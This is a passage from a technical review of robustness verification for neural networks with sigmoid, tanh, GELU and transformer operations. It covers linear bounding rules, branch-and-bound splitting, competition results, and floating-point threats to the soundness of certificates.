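Because no rule for single neurons was reliably best, Zhang, Wu and colleagues defined tightness by the bounds on the network's outputs. A choice of lines is network-wise tightest if no other sound choice gives any output a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound over the input region. Such a choice is therefore enough to prove any property of the output ranges that can be proved with other sound lines. The definition does not include a method for finding one.

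Finding such lines is a non-convex problem for two reasons. The slopes of successive layers multiply each other, as Lyu and colleagues had noted. The constraints also change during the search, because each line must be sound on its neuron's input interval, which depends on the lines in earlier layers. Zhang, Wu and colleagues conclude that solving the problem is impractical for deeper networks. A gradient search can still find good lines, but non-convexity means they are not guaranteed to be the best.

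They solve two special cases. In a network with one hidden layer, the input intervals are exact and the problem is convex, so a gradient search can find the optimum. (Their printed algorithm needs a correction. When the chord is the upper line, it lets the lower line touch the curve anywhere in the interval. On [−4, 1] that includes points to the right of −0.488, where the tangent is unsound.)

### Non-negative weights

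The second case needs no search. Suppose that all weights after the first layer are non-negative, and that each input enters the first layer with weights of only one sign. Raising an input then raises every neuron in the network or lowers every neuron. The proof that NeWise's lines are optimal here has three steps:

1. All neurons reach their minimum at the same corner of the input box.
2. No later weight is negative, so a lower bound on an output uses only lower lines, each evaluated at the left end of its neuron's interval.
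3. The tangent at the left end is exact there, or the chord is, so no layer adds any error.

The upper bound works the same way at the opposite corner. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues replace the three negative weights in their example with positive ones, the output range becomes [1.430, 10.570], which is exactly the true range, 12σ(−2) to 12σ(2).

The theorem is correct, but it covers networks that hardly need linear bounds. Running the network on the two corners gives the exact range of such an output, and so does interval arithmetic.

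Even exact ranges for the scores can give a weaker robustness certificate than bounds on the difference between them. Robustness depends on that difference, and subtracting one row of non-negative weights from another usually produces negative weights. Suppose two classes have scores σ(x) + 0.1 and σ(x), with x between −2 and 2. The exact ranges are [0.219, 0.981] and [0.119, 0.881]. These overlap, so comparing them cannot prove that the first score is higher, even though it always is, by 0.1. A verifier that bounds the difference directly cancels σ(x) and gets 0.1.

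In tests on 22 sigmoid networks with non-negative weights, NeWise always certified the largest average radius, 3 to 61 per cent above VeriNet's. The abstract's figure of up to 251.28 per cent improvement in certified bounds comes from a table of standard deviations, which measure how much the radii vary between images rather than how large they are.

The constraint on the weights can also reduce accuracy. The networks in these tests classified about 90 per cent of MNIST digits correctly but only about 40 per cent of CIFAR10 photographs. Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out that people do use non-negative networks to detect malware and spam.

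### Input intervals that are too wide

Wu and colleagues attribute the inconsistent results to the choice of interval. A verifier fits its lines to the interval it has computed, but in deeper layers that interval is wider than the neuron's true range. Lines that are tight on the computed interval may therefore be loose on the values that occur.

Suppose that a neuron's true input range is [−1, 1] but the verifier has computed [−2, 2]. NeWise's upper line, the tangent at 2, is 0.045 above the activation at z = 1. The tangent at 1 touches the activation there, is lower than NeWise's line on all of [−1, 1], and is still sound on [−2, 2]. To choose it, the verifier would need the endpoints of the true range, and finding them is as hard as the original verification problem.

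DualApp estimates the true range from inside. It runs the network on inputs from the allowed region and records the smallest and largest value that enters each neuron. The upper line is the tangent at the largest recorded value, provided that this tangent is sound on the whole computed interval. If it isn't, DualApp uses the line that starts at the left end of the curve and touches it further right. The lower line follows the mirror image of this rule, and the chord replaces either line where it is sound. A poor estimate of the true range costs only tightness, because the soundness check always uses the computed interval. (The printed formula starts the fallback line at the smallest recorded value, which would be unsound. It has to start at the lower limit of the computed interval.)

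Wu and colleagues propose two ways to choose the inputs. The first draws 1,000 at random. The second moves the original image one step for each neuron and each direction, changing every pixel value according to the sign of that neuron's gradient.

By sampling random inputs, DualApp certified average radii 0.5 to 29 per cent larger than VeriNet's on 17 sigmoid networks. Of the five tools tested, it had the largest average radius on all but one of these networks, where NeWise's was 3 per cent larger. On tanh and arctan networks, DualApp's radii were only 0.2 to 3.3 per cent larger than VeriNet's. Sampling made DualApp about 3 to 17 times slower than the other tools on all but the smallest sigmoid network. On 16 further sigmoid networks, the gradient version always certified a larger radius than the sampling version, but took longer.

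The results only partly fit Wu and colleagues' explanation. Random sampling covers little of a neuron's range when the neuron has many inputs, because the inputs' effects mostly cancel. With 784 pixels of equal weight, 1,000 uniformly drawn images would reach only about 7 per cent of the way from the centre of the range to either limit. With a step as large as the allowed perturbation, the gradient method finds the exact limits in the first layer and should come close in later layers when the perturbation is small. Yet the certified radius was largest when the step was only about 0.45 times the allowed perturbation. The best touching points therefore seem to lie well inside the true range, nearer the middle than DualApp's reasoning implies.

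### The tangent at the unperturbed value

Xiao, Bai and colleagues object to both earlier approaches. They prove that minimizing the area gives the tightest bounds through one layer, but in deeper networks VeriNet, which minimizes the area, sometimes does worse than DeepCert. NeWise's guarantee covers only monotonic networks, which few people use.

Their own rule for S-shaped functions uses m, the neuron's input for the unperturbed image. The tangent at m is the upper line if m is zero or positive, and the lower line if m is negative. For the other line, and whenever this tangent is unsound, the rule uses either the chord or a line that passes through one end of the curve and is tangent to it at another point.

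In the first layer, m is the midpoint of the interval, so the tangent at m gives the least area. In later layers, the computed interval can extend further on one side of m than on the other. Ti-Lin then uses the value at the original image rather than the middle of the interval. DualApp's random inputs probably lead to similar touching points in fully connected networks, since the recorded values stay close to m.

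Xiao and colleagues tested Ti-Lin on convolutional networks with ten images each. Its average radius was less than 2 per cent larger than VeriNet's on all but three networks. On those three, which were six-layer MNIST networks, it was 8 to 21 per cent larger. VeriNet's radius was also unusually far below DeepCert's on those three, although the two rules give very similar lines, so something other than the lines may have caused the gap. On 12 CIFAR10 networks with tanh or arctan, Ti-Lin, VeriNet and DeepCert had identical average radii to the five decimal places printed when the change to each pixel was limited. The rules can hardly differ when input intervals are narrow, because the curve is then almost straight.

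### Two search parameters for a whole network

In *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, König, Zhang and colleagues (2024) search for lines that raise the lower bound on the network's output, without using any definition of tightness for single neurons. Their search has far fewer variables than a gradient search over every touching point.

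The search has a starting point and a multiplier, which all neurons share. Each neuron's line first touches the curve at the starting point, and the program multiplies the touching point by the multiplier until the line is sound. A general-purpose configuration tool called SMAC chooses the two numbers. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, picks a promising pair, runs the verifier, and repeats this 150 times for each image. (As printed, the soundness check compares the line with the curve at the touching point, where they are always equal. A working check has to test the ends of the interval.)

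The tests used 16 combinations of network and perturbation size, with 100 images each. The baseline was CROWN, which also tuned its lines by gradient search on the sigmoid networks but not on the tanh network. König and colleagues report that their method improved the average output bound by 25 per cent. They calculate this by dividing each improvement by the new bound, so a rise from −15.611 to −5.506 counts as 184 per cent. The usual calculation divides by the old bound, which gives 65 per cent for that case and about 15 per cent on average.

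The number of certified cases rose only from 252 to 260 out of 1,600. Many of the improved bounds were still far below zero, including the one that rose to −5.506, where the method certified one image instead of none.

Surprisingly, two shared parameters beat a gradient search with separate variables for each neuron. The gradient search may have stopped too early or reached a poor local optimum. It may also have left the intermediate input intervals untuned, while König and colleagues' parameters affect every layer. The result is therefore weak evidence against gradient tuning in general.

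### Area as a starting point

A smaller enclosed area does not reliably give a stronger certificate. NeWise's example shows that lines enclosing much less area can fail to certify a network when lines enclosing more area succeed, and its tests on convolutional sigmoid networks show that this also happens in trained networks. Network-wise tightness is the right criterion in principle, but only for the quantity that the verifier needs to bound, which is usually a difference between scores.

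Area is more useful for choosing the lines a search starts from. The fixed rules and the two-parameter search date from 2024 or earlier, while newer verifiers such as SLiR tune their lines for each output. SLiR's initial lines can enclose much less area than α-CROWN's. In Kern and colleagues' 2026 tests on one sigmoid and one tanh network, SLiR certified more images than α-CROWN before tuning, but the lead almost disappeared once both had tuned their lines.

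These are two different programs on two networks, so the initial lines may not explain the whole difference. A decisive experiment would use one verifier and vary only the starting lines, comparing the least-area lines, the tangents at the ends and the tangents at the unperturbed value. It would run each start on the same images with no tuning, with a few tuning steps, and with tuning until the bound stopped improving. Half of the runs should keep the neurons' input intervals fixed, to separate the effect of better lines from that of narrower intervals. If all starts certified the same images after full tuning, the least-area start would only save time. If the least-area start still certified more, it would also be leading the search to better local optima.

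## How much looseness these operations add and what splitting removes

Even the best linear bounds leave some looseness. In the earlier two-neuron example, y = σ(x) − σ(x/2) with x in [−4, 1], the best lower bound that tuning gives is y ≥ −0.201, but the true minimum is −0.150. A verifier can close the gap by splitting the range of x and bounding each piece separately.

### Where the looseness comes from

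A linear bound can be loose for three reasons:

- **Line error.** A straight line cannot follow a curve, so it leaves a gap even when the input interval is exact.
- **Interval error.** In deeper layers, the computed interval is wider than the range the neuron really takes, so the lines must cover values that never occur.
- **Dependence error.** Separate bounds on two quantities allow pairs of values that no single input produces.

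When a verifier overestimates a neuron's input interval, the bounding lines become looser too. If the true interval is [−1, 1], the sigmoid's least-area upper and lower lines are parallel and 0.009 apart. If the verifier computes [−2, 2] instead, they are 0.054 apart, almost six times as far. The looser lines then widen the intervals in the next layer.

### How the error shrinks with the interval

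For a smooth function, the error of a linear bound shrinks with the square of the interval's width w. If the second derivative stays between −M and M, the tangent at the midpoint misses the curve by at most Mt²/2 at distance t from the midpoint. Since t is at most w/2, the tangent's error is at most Mw²/8. The chord's error has the same limit. If the chord crosses the curve, shifting it up or down by Mw²/8 makes it a valid bound, and its error still shrinks with w². For the sigmoid, M is 0.0962, so Mw²/8 is about 0.012w².

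The largest gap between a product and one of its McCormick planes is the product of the two interval widths, so halving one factor's interval only halves the gap. For ReLU on an interval of width w centred at zero, the chord is w/4 too high at the kink. This error shrinks only in proportion to w, but a split at zero removes it completely.

| Operation and split | Largest gap before | Largest gap in each piece |
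|---|---|---|
| Chord of the sigmoid on [0, 2], split at 1 | 0.0409 | 0.0071 and 0.0116 |
| One plane for xy, x in [−1, 2] and y in [0, 3], split at x = 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 and 4.5 |
| The same product, also split at y = 1.5 | 9 | 2.25 in all four |
| Chord of ReLU on [−1, 1], split at 0 | 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

Splitting can also reduce dependence error if it narrows both quantities. For x·x with x in [−1, 2], the McCormick planes give a lower bound of only −2. Splitting x at 0.5 raises this bound to −0.5, and splitting at 0 gives the exact minimum, 0. A query and a key come from different neurons, so splitting one leaves the other's interval unchanged. In the layer normalization example with a small variance, narrowing the centred value to [0.5, 1] leaves the interval bound at 10 unless the verifier also recomputes the variance.

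### Branch and bound on a curved function

Branch and bound keeps a list of pieces still to prove. It takes a piece, splits it, bounds both halves, discards any half that satisfies the property and puts the rest back on the list. The proof is complete when the list is empty.

In the two-neuron example, the first split is at the midpoint, x = −1.5. On the right half, the lower bound then equals the minimum, −0.138, so only the left half needs another split.

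| Pieces | Lower bound on y | Distance below the true minimum |
|---|---|---|
| [−4, 1] | −0.201 | 0.051 |
| [−4, −1.5] and [−1.5, 1] | −0.165 | 0.015 |
| [−4, −2.75], [−2.75, −1.5] and [−1.5, 1] | −0.155 | 0.004 |

Each split cuts the remaining error to less than a third, close to the quarter that the square law predicts. One split is enough to prove y ≥ −0.17.

Here x is the network's only input, so splitting its interval narrows every neuron's interval. Image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so their verifiers usually split the input intervals of individual neurons instead. Until recently, most of these verifiers did this only for ReLU neurons.

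### GenBaB: where to split

Shi and colleagues built GenBaB to split any nonlinear operation. Splitting a ReLU at zero makes sense because each half is then exactly linear. Splitting a curved function at zero doesn't have this advantage, and the midpoint of the interval is not always a good choice either.

GenBaB splits at the point that minimizes the area between the upper and lower lines, summed over the two pieces. The next table shows this area for the sigmoid on [−2, 3], using the least-area lines on each piece.

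| Split point | Area on the left | Area on the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.531 |
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.274 | 0.355 |
| 0.5, the midpoint | 0.125 | 0.161 | 0.286 |
| 1.5 | 0.158 | 0.029 | 0.187 |

The best split point is near 1.5. The left piece is then nearly symmetric about the inflection point, and two lines fit an S-shaped curve well on such an interval. The right piece is short and fairly flat.

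Solving this problem at every split would take too long, so GenBaB does it in advance. For each pair (l, u) on a fine grid, it finds the best split point and stores it in a table. During verification it looks up the nearest pair, and splits at the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. GenBaB builds the table once per network, which took from 49 seconds for a sigmoid network to 761 seconds for an LSTM.

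GenBaB splits the range of a value that enters an operation. An LSTM's memory cell, for instance, feeds both a product and a tanh, so one split narrows the input of both. The split point in the table minimizes the total area between the linear bounds of these operations, or the total volume for functions of several inputs.

### GenBaB: which neuron to split

A network offers thousands of possible splits, and running back-substitution for each would be too slow. GenBaB estimates the result with a shortcut:

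1. When it first computes the neurons' input intervals, it saves the linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's input.
2. For each candidate split, it computes new lines only for the operations that read the neuron. This gives a bound of the form A·z + c, where z is the neuron's value.
3. It replaces z by the saved linear bound and evaluates the result over the input box.

An older rule for ReLU, called BaBSR, stops earlier and drops the linear term instead of carrying it to the input.

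After a split, the new lines are sound only where z is on the correct side of the split point p, but the last step of back-substitution still ranges over the whole input box. GenBaB handles this with a method from β-CROWN, an earlier verifier for ReLU networks. On the piece where z ≤ p, the term β(z − p) is never positive for β ≥ 0, so

y ≥ y + β(z − p).

A lower bound on the right-hand side over the whole box is therefore also valid for that piece. The optimizer tunes β together with the lines.

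To save time, GenBaB does not recompute the intervals of the other neurons after a split. It therefore reduces line error at the split neuron but leaves most interval error. The α,β-CROWN team has since added Clip-and-Verify, which also tightens intervals in the inner layers. In the 2025 competition report, the team says Clip-and-Verify can cut the problem size and running time by more than half when verifying networks that certify the stability of a controller.

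### Results with and without splitting

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on small colour photographs with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel and a limit of 300 seconds per image. The next table shows how many of 100 images were certified. "Basic splitting" uses a generalized BaBSR and always splits at the midpoint. The second-to-last column adds GenBaB's choice of neuron, and the last column also adds its stored split points.

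| Network | No splitting | Basic splitting | With neuron choice | With split points too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid, 6 layers of 100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid, 6 layers of 200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh, 4 layers of 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
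| Sine, 4 layers of 200 | 2 | 8 | 34 | 35 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 200 | 33 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |
| Total | 271 | 361 | 531 | 558 |

Splitting roughly doubled the number of certified images. Choosing the neuron well added 170 images, while choosing the split point added only 27, most of them on GELU networks. This smaller effect fits the earlier finding that area does not reliably predict the output bound. The sample favours splitting because it excludes every image that plain CROWN could certify and every image on which an attack succeeded.

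The gain was much smaller on the eight digit networks from the earlier comparison of fixed and tuned lines, where the images were not selected for difficulty. Splitting raised the number of images verified from 553 to 585 out of 800. On the three LSTMs in the earlier comparison with Prover, it added two to five images per network.

Splitting certified no additional images on two of the digit networks. The sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons stayed at 62 certified images, and the tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons stayed at 65, although the attack had failed on more than 90 images for each network. Shi and colleagues say that the bounds before splitting were typically too loose on the remaining images, possibly because these networks were not trained to be robust.

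Loose bounds are hard to repair by splitting because each extra split per branch doubles the number of pieces. Suppose 100 neurons each contribute 0.01 to the looseness, and splitting a neuron removes its whole contribution. If the initial bound is −0.205, every branch needs 21 splits to bring it above zero, which gives about two million pieces. If it is −0.505, every branch needs 51 splits, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces. Curved functions need even more splits, because one split removes only part of a neuron's error.

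### Vision transformers, where splitting ReLU was almost enough

The largest gains were on small vision transformers with one or two layers. These contain ReLUs as well as products, divisions, squares, square roots and exponentials, so Shi and colleagues could compare splitting all of these operations with splitting only the ReLUs.

| Transformer | No splitting | ReLUs only | All operations | Ceiling |
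|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Of the 220 extra images, 213 needed only ReLU splits. The result was similar on a benchmark of networks for planning power plant output, where GenBaB proved 16 of the 22 provable cases without splitting, 21 by splitting only ReLUs and all 22 by splitting every operation.

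The scaling laws may explain this. A change of only 1/255 per pixel keeps input intervals narrow, so a smooth function is almost straight while ReLU still has its kink. On a centred interval of width 0.1, ReLU's chord is 0.025 too high at the kink, but the sigmoid's line error is at most 0.00012. Splitting a ReLU neuron also removes its line error entirely. The smooth operations could matter more for larger perturbations or deeper transformers, where intervals are wider.

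The comparison measures how much looseness splitting can remove in 300 seconds. Looseness in softmax or the products may be harder to remove by splitting, so the result doesn't show that ReLU caused 97 per cent of the looseness.

### Turning a product into a ReLU

The exact lower envelope of a product is the higher of two McCormick planes, P₁ and P₂. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* writes this as

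max(P₁, P₂) = P₁ + ReLU(P₂ − P₁),

so that methods developed for ReLU also apply to products. Replacing the ReLU by its lower line, with slope α, gives (1 − α)P₁ + αP₂. This is the same family of mixtures that GenBaB tunes.

The method, BuFFeT, tunes α but does not split the new ReLUs. Splitting them would divide the rectangle along its diagonal, and on each triangle one plane would equal the exact lower envelope. In the product example above, this would reduce the largest gap between the product and its lower plane from 9 to 2.25, while halving the interval of x would reduce it to 4.5. The upper bound would need a separate ReLU.

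BuFFeT also has a faster version that sets α to 0 or 1 without a search, depending on whether the ReLU's input interval extends further below or above zero. If the two factors range freely over the rectangle, the interval always extends equally far both ways. In the example, P₂ − P₁ is 3x + 3y − 6, which ranges from −9 to 9. The rule can therefore favor one plane only if the program uses a tighter interval, for example one computed from linear bounds that connect both factors to the network's input.

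The experiments covered 1,400 tasks on ten transformers that classify reviews, including TinyBERT, a small version of the language model BERT. The baseline was Shi and colleagues' 2020 verifier, which always uses the same plane. With one layer, the certified radii were about the same. With six layers, they were up to 1.8 times as large for the fast version and up to 3.6 times as large for the tuned one. These are best cases, not averages, but the growth with depth is consistent with products becoming looser as their input intervals widen. Tuning took 33 to 97 times as long as the baseline. For the six-layer models on film reviews, the average time rose from 11 to 974 seconds.

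The BuFFeT tests are more informative about products than GenBaB's, because BuFFeT changes only the planes for products and keeps the earlier bounds for other operations.

### Splitting the physics as well as the network

When a neural network controls a machine, the network's output changes the machine's state, which becomes the network's next input. A safety proof must follow this loop for many steps, and the equations of motion are usually nonlinear too. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) put the network and the equations into one graph so that linear bounds can pass through both. This keeps the dependence between successive states, which a verifier loses if it analyses the network and the physics separately.

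The method starts from a piecewise-linear enclosure of each equation over a grid of states. To get a single lower plane with slopes a, it computes the offset

b = min over all grid points p of (L(p) − a·p),

where L(p) is the enclosure's lower value at p. Every choice of slopes is therefore sound, as in SLiR, and an optimizer can tune them. If the proof fails, a branch-and-bound algorithm called CLIPPER can split either a neuron in the controller or one coordinate of the state along a grid line. Splitting a coordinate tightens every equation that reads it.

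Akinwande and colleagues prove that the new planes are never looser than the old ones if the slopes stay the same, and they report significant improvements over earlier tools. But these splits cannot remove the gap between the original enclosure and the true equation. That gap depends on how fine the grid is.

### Constraints across several neurons

PRIMA (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reduces dependence error without splitting the proof into separate cases. In the earlier example with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, both neurons have the input interval [−2, 2], but z₂ must be 0 when z₁ is 2. PRIMA takes overlapping groups of typically three to five neurons, encloses each group's possible joint inputs in a polytope, and computes linear constraints on the group's outputs together. A linear programming solver then uses these constraints. The method covers sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling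 as well as ReLU, and Müller and colleagues report certifying up to 30 per cent more images than earlier work on sigmoid networks and up to 34 per cent more on tanh networks. On the eight digit networks, however, PRIMA certified 444 images, compared with 553 for α,β-CROWN without splitting and 585 with it. These figures compare whole verifiers, so they don't show that joint constraints are less useful than splits, and a verifier could use both.

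### What the competitions measure

The field's annual competition compares verifiers on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses whether its machine has a graphics processor. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks seven tools on 25 benchmarks, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Only about a third of the benchmarks contain sigmoids, attention or other smooth operations, so the overall ranking mostly reflects performance on ReLU networks.

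The two benchmarks with the widest range of smooth operations, one on vision transformers and one on power systems, were in the extended track because fewer than half of the participants voted to include them in the main one. Only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT list the vision transformers among the benchmarks they entered. Those models are also easier to bound than ordinary transformers, because they have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, replaced layer normalization with batch normalization. The next competition was scheduled for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

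### The share of each operation

Few studies isolate how much one operation adds to the total looseness. The closest tests on whole transformers split only the ReLUs or tune only the product planes, and they measure how much that technique improves the result rather than how much looseness the operation caused. Rezazadeh and Davoodi broke down the looseness for tiny attention models, but they relied on a dense grid of inputs, which is impossible for an image or a sentence.

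Researchers could measure how much looseness one operation adds by replacing its bounds with much tighter ones and keeping the rest fixed, but the amounts would not add up to the total, because a tighter bound early in a network also narrows the intervals that later operations receive. For example, when a sigmoid's input interval shrinks from [−2, 2] to [−1, 1], its upper and lower lines move almost six times closer together, and one could credit that gain either to the sigmoid or to the layer that supplied the narrower interval.

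## Whether bounds proved on paper hold on a computer

The soundness proofs for these bounds use exact real numbers, but verifiers and networks run on computers that round. A certificate therefore depends on three separate claims:

- the bounding formula is sound in exact arithmetic,
- the program implements the formula correctly,
- the network stays within the bounds when a computer runs it with rounding.

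Most neural network software uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 significant binary digits. Each basic operation can therefore introduce a relative error of up to 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

### Why curved functions are more exposed

ReLU returns either zero or its own input, so a computer evaluates it exactly. Its lower line is also exact if the slope is 0 or 1, and only the chord needs a division. For the sigmoid or GELU, almost every quantity used to compute a line is approximate. The touching point comes from a search that stops early, and the exponential and the error function (which GELU uses to compute Φ) come from library routines that have their own errors.

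The computed slope of a chord can be badly wrong on a narrow interval. Suppose l and u are 10⁻⁶ apart, near z = 0.9. The sigmoid changes by about 2 × 10⁻⁷ over the interval, but adjacent 32-bit numbers near the sigmoid's values there are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Rounding the two values can change their difference by up to that much, so the computed slope can be wrong by almost 30 per cent. A program can avoid the division by using the curve's slope at the midpoint and then computing a sound offset for that slope, as SLiR does for any slope.

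### Repairing a misplaced tangent

On [−2, 3], the upper tangent should touch the curve at z ≈ 0.9166. If the search for this point stops to its left, the tangent is too low at z = −2 by about a quarter of the error in the touching point, so a search accurate to a millionth can still leave the line a quarter of a millionth too low. Using the right end of the search bracket avoids this, but that is guaranteed only in exact arithmetic.

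To make the rounding visible, suppose the search stops at 0.91 and the computer keeps only four decimal places. The slope at 0.91 is then 0.2046. The table shows three ways to choose the offset. The sigmoid's value at z = −2 is 0.1192029.

| Offset | Value | Line at z = −2 | Position at z = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the tangent at 0.91 | 0.5268 | 0.1176 | 0.0016 below the curve |
| From the left end, rounded to nearest | 0.5284 | 0.1192 | 0.000003 below the curve |
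| From the left end, rounded up | 0.5285 | 0.1193 | 0.0001 above the curve |

The exact offset for a line through the left end is σ(−2) + 2 × 0.2046, or about 0.5284029. The line is unsound if this offset is rounded to the nearest representable number, but sound if it is rounded up.

The program also has to check σ(z) − 0.2046z at the right end and at the interior touching point. An error in the touching point matters much less here because the expression is flat at its maximum. Evaluating it a distance δ away lowers the result by at most about 0.048δ², or 5 × 10⁻⁸ when δ = 0.001. A small safety margin can cover this, but the margin must also cover the error of the exponential routine.

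### Checking the formulas by machine

Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, describe how ProveSound checks a bounding rule for all networks up to a size limit:

1. A researcher writes the rule in a small language called ConstraintFlow.
2. ProveSound builds a symbolic network that contains only the neuron to be bounded, its inputs and any other neurons that the rule needs. All their values and bounds are unknowns.
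3. It assumes that the existing bounds hold and applies the rule.
4. It asks the logic solver Z3 whether the new bounds can fail.

If they cannot, the rule is sound wherever it applies, because the proof assumes nothing about the rest of the network. The number of back-substitution steps depends on the network, so the researcher supplies a condition that should hold after every step, such as "the expression is still a lower bound", and ProveSound checks that each step preserves it.

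Singh and colleagues proved rules for ReLU, maximum, minimum, addition, multiplication, weighted sums and pooling, in verifiers that include DeepPoly, CROWN and DeepZ. They also covered the absolute value, as well as HardSigmoid, HardTanh and HardSwish, which are piecewise approximations to smooth activations. For DeepPoly, checking the product rule took about 2 seconds, max-pooling 197 seconds and weighted sums 890 seconds. The pooling proof covers up to 10 inputs, and the proof for weighted sums covers up to 2,048 neurons per layer, with any number of layers.

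Singh and colleagues had inserted the errors that ProveSound found at random, so their experiment shows that ProveSound can detect faulty rules, but not how often published rules are faulty.

ProveSound leaves out the sigmoid and tanh because formulas with exponentials may be undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine the truth of every such formula. Singh and colleagues suggest using solvers that work to a small tolerance, as LinSyn does with dReal.

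A soundness proof also does not show that a rule is tight. For HardSwish on intervals [l, u] with l < −3 and u > 0, the printed upper line seems to be missing a division by u − l. On [−4, 2], the line reaches 10 at x = 2, where HardSwish is about 1.67. The line is still sound, so ProveSound should accept it.

### Errors in working verifiers

ProveSound checks a rule written in ConstraintFlow, not the code of a verifier such as α,β-CROWN. Errors in that code are hard to find because, when one verifier reports a proof and nobody finds a counterexample, the result may still be wrong.

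For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to have known counterexamples, so any verifier that claims to prove robustness in one of these cases is wrong. For each selected input, they chose a point near the edge of the allowed region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while also training it to resist attacks elsewhere. They kept only the 206 counterexamples that strong attacks had failed to find. One of those attacks used 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each.

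The table gives the number of false proofs. The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for the versions that split neurons' ranges.

| Networks | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling with ReLU | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh | 18 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 | Not supported |
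| Other ReLU networks | 137 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Average pooling is linear and needs no relaxation, yet it caused all the false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Both use auto_LiRPA, which treated pooling windows as if they never overlapped or left gaps. When windows did, it gave unsound results without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the error.

The cause of Marabou's false proofs on tanh networks and transformers is unknown. Its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, an external optimization solver. Marabou had also marked every case in a vision transformer benchmark as verified at the 2023 competition, and the organisers later traced that result to problems with an external solver. These errors occurred on networks with smooth operations, but nobody has shown that a faulty tangent or softmax bound caused them.

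The absence of false proofs on sigmoid networks is weak evidence that the bounds hold on a computer. There were only 11 counterexamples, ten of them on one network, and a verifier that runs out of time returns no result that could be false. The 2025 competition included a version of this benchmark, but Kaulen and colleagues list only ReLU networks in it, so that version could not reveal errors in the bounds for smooth functions.

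### The network that actually runs

Rounding affects both the verifier's calculation and the network's own. Luna does not account for the verifier's rounding. LeCates and Wu state that its guarantees, like those of the leading tools, hold only up to floating-point error. DeepZ and DeepPoly, by contrast, were designed to account for the verifier's rounding.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that even this is not enough. A verifier can correctly bound the exact network and still fail to bound the network that a computer runs. The reason is that the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so

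(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

Interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, gives [0, 2] for the first order and [1, 1] for the second. Both intervals contain the exact answer, 1. But a verifier that uses the second order would certify a minimum of 1 for a network that uses the first order and outputs 0.

If the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the network, its interval also contains the network's result. But the order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on networks built to expose this problem, and all of them gave false certificates. The test doesn't show how often such failures occur with ordinary trained networks.

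An activation function can also lose properties that a bounding rule relies on when it is computed in floating point. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests 57 properties of common activation functions, including GELU, the sigmoid and tanh, on every possible 32-bit input and finds that 44 hold. For functions in the standard mathematical library, such as the exponential and the square root, 42 of 58 properties hold.

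Rounding can make SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), decrease, although it always increases in exact arithmetic. At x = 15 its computed value is 15/16 = 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286, the computer cannot store 1 + x exactly and rounds it up to 16.00000381. The denominator then grows by a larger proportion than the numerator, and the result falls to 0.93749994. A verifier that takes the value at the left end of an input interval as the minimum would therefore miss a lower output.

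The properties include symmetry, monotonicity and exact inverses as well as linear bounds, so the 13 failures do not mean that 13 linear relaxations are unsound. A very small rounding error can break an exact inverse.

### How much the rounding matters

Verifier developers can reasonably reply that these errors are tiny. In the two-neuron network where NeWise's lines succeed, the proved lower bound is 0.164, while 32-bit rounding would change the output by at most a few millionths. The relaxation also provides slack, because the true minimum is 0.334. A line that crosses the curve by 10⁻⁷ will rarely lead to a false certificate.

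However, a proof is supposed to cover every input, and some common procedures leave almost no margin for rounding error. The search for a certified radius stops where the lower bound is almost zero, and branch and bound discards a piece as soon as its lower bound is positive, even if barely. Splitting also reduces the slack between the lines and the curve. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs to a trained network that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims.

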